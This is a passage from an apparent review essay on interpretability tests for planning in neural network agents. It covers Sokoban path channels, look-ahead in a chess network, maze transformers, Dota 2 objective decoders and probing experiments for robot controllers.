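Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later studied the network's weights in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* and found that 59 of its 96 channels store paths. Each channel holds one number for every square, and a high number in a path channel means, for example, that a box on that square will go right. Removing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Doing the same to a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels alone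 does not explain the difference.

The connections between channels extend a path one square at a time, forward from a box or backward from a target. They therefore encode which square a move leads to, which is part of a model of the game's dynamics. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values that travel back along a path and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two routes lead from the same box, they inhibit each other until only the stronger remains. When the researchers cut the connections between the two directions in one such level, both routes stayed active. They found the same mechanisms in four other networks they trained separately.

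The network therefore compares routes through a kind of race, which shorter routes usually win because they link the box to the target sooner. The strength of a path does not reflect the reward it would earn, and Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The agent still plans in the sense that matters here, because it chooses its moves by working out where they lead, but its method is specialized for finding paths on a grid.

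Their results also partly explain the earlier failures to steer the agent. Editing the channels for the agent's own movement worked in 53% of cases, compared with 21% for the best probe-based edits. The probe had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave teams of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but not the answers or access to the web. The teams reproduced 8.3 of 11 findings on average. They did best on the probing results, did less well on the interventions, and missed the bidirectional planning. The AI models may have encountered the original paper in training, which could have helped them.

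### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and studied the network that proposes moves, a 15-layer transformer that treats each square as a token. They used about 22,500 puzzles with a single best line of play, which this network solved and a weaker version did not. They count each side's moves separately, so the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply.

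To find out where the network keeps information about that third move, the researchers altered each board slightly and copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, copying the activations on the third move's landing square reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, excluding the altered square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55. One attention head in layer 12 often passes information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero in that head reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles.

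A probe could also predict the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Jenner and colleagues chose the puzzles because the network solves them, which makes such a high score possible, and the results do not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. They also note that they studied a single line of play and did not test whether the network compares several.

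Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that question using 609 puzzles chosen for analysing alternative lines. Disturbing the squares that mattered to one line often made the network choose the other. This suggests that the network had represented both lines, though two separate heuristics, each favouring a different first move, might produce the same switch. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, but the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low.

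A network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that the same network would choose after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer had the correct move but the final output did not. Nearly half of these puzzles ended in checkmate. Jenner and colleagues' tests gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97% of the puzzles, the network estimated higher winning chances after the correct move than after the move it chose.

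Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favour safe play, while most of the forgotten solutions involve giving up a piece. Steering the network away from safe play restored the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Researchers testing a policy therefore have to compare the decoded plan with the action the policy finally takes. An edit to the plan can change the probability of an action without changing which action is most probable.

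### Solving mazes without retrieving the path

A policy can perform well on new layouts without planning. Fang and Rajan's gridworld transformer took shortcuts without needing to attend to the states between the agent and the goal, and masking gave the same result in their tree mazes. They also measured the influence of each remembered transition using integrated gradients, which estimates how much each input contributes to an output. Transitions near the agent and near the goal had a strong influence, while those in between had little or none.

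An algorithm that plans a path when it makes a decision would need those intermediate transitions. Fang and Rajan therefore conclude that their network does not plan, and they contrast this with earlier studies that had inferred planning from the behaviour of similar agents.

Their test doesn't rule out that the network traces the path to the reward earlier, while it processes its experience. It may do so, since it caches results in its context tokens in the tree mazes. Under the definition that Bush and colleagues use, this would not count as planning because the comparison has to happen at the moment of choice, but a broader definition might include it. A researcher could test for earlier planning by blocking attention between the context tokens along the path, as well as attention from the query token.

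### Predicting an agent's next objective

OpenAI Five was a team of five LSTM agents that beat the world champions at Dota 2, a video game in which two teams try to destroy each other's buildings. In *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019) trained small nonlinear networks to predict future events from the agents' hidden states, such as which building a player would attack next. The target was 1 just before the event and smaller at earlier times, so the output also indicated how soon the event would happen.

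On 1,000 self-play games, the decoders' predictions were more accurate and reached further ahead the longer the agents had trained. The decoders could often identify an objective 30 to 90 seconds in advance. The researchers interpret this as evidence of planning. In one game against the champions, a decoder predicted an attack on a tower, and the prediction disappeared when an enemy came to defend the tower.

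The decoders also predicted which buildings the enemy team would destroy, and kept improving at this until the end of training. An agent doesn't plan its opponent's attacks, so its memory must contain information about where the game is heading. The same information could explain why the decoders can predict the agent's own objectives. Raiman and colleagues did not edit the hidden states, and they report no decoder trained on the observations alone. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), OpenAI's main paper on the project, raises the question of whether an agent plans to attack a tower or does as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. If dealing damage nearby reliably destroys the tower, a decoder will predict the attack in both cases.

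Accurately predicting an agent's future is weaker evidence of planning than showing that the agent compared alternatives. The box-pushing robot that looks up its release speed would pass a prediction test, because its box nearly always stops on the target. A useful control is to predict the agent's future from its past behaviour alone. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for agents in a virtual version of a fruit-fly experiment. It tests whether an agent's LSTM activity before a turn predicts the turn's direction, and it separates agents with such internal signals from agents whose behaviour is simply easy to predict.

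### Adaptive robot controllers

No published study appears to have run all four tests on a robot controller that infers friction, mass or size. Most probes of such controllers decode information about the present or the past. In *SleepWalking* (2026), for example, linear probes on a walking robot without vision recovered its previous action with an R² of 0.97. The network also formed an estimate of the terrain and revised it with each contact, which is good evidence that it updates beliefs but not that it plans.

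A controller's design is also weak evidence about planning. *DexWorldModel* (2026) calls vision-language-action models "fundamentally reactive systems" because they have no explicit model of dynamics. The Sokoban agent has none either, but it learned to plan under favourable conditions. It had nine layers of computation before each move, a memory laid out like the board, and a game in which a single mistake could make the puzzle unsolvable. An LSTM that controls a robot hand typically runs once per action and can often correct a poor movement a fraction of a second later, so training rewards planning less.

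Some newer robot policies are trained to predict the future as well as to choose actions. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) distinguishes policies that generate a future before they act from policies that predict the future only during training and then act on the current observation. A probe for future states would probably succeed on both kinds, because both were trained to predict them. A better test is to erase the future information and measure how much the actions change, and the paper includes an experiment of this type.

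Extra thinking time is hard to test on an adaptive policy because a pause is evidence about the environment. If a researcher freezes a simulated hand after its LSTM has commanded a movement, then feeds the LSTM the same observation ten times, the input matches what it would receive if the object were very heavy or a joint had jammed. The LSTM's estimates may shift, and its next action may get worse even if it plans. The researcher should therefore pause the hand when stillness is normal, such as when it is waiting above the object, and use a probe to check that the friction and mass estimates stay the same.

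Researchers can check the tests on robots designed to plan. *VIP-Loco* (2026) describes a legged robot whose planner uses a learned internal model to predict and optimize its trajectory. If the tests failed to detect planning in this robot, a negative result on an ordinary LSTM controller would be weak evidence that the controller doesn't plan.

Researchers could also use the Sokoban method to test whether a controller's beliefs affect its plans. Suppose a robot can reach a goal by a short route over a steep ramp or a long route on level ground, and the ramp is impassable when the floor is slippery. The robot first walks on a level stretch, where it can estimate the friction but can't yet start on either route. The researcher trains a probe to predict which route the robot will take, then writes a lower friction into the robot's memory. If the robot plans, the predicted route should switch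 from the ramp to the level ground before the robot turns. A robot that has only learned to go around when the floor is slippery would switch too, so some test layouts should have a ramp shallow enough to climb even on a slippery floor, a combination left out of training. On these layouts, a robot that simulates the climb should keep to the ramp, while one that follows the learned rule would still go around.
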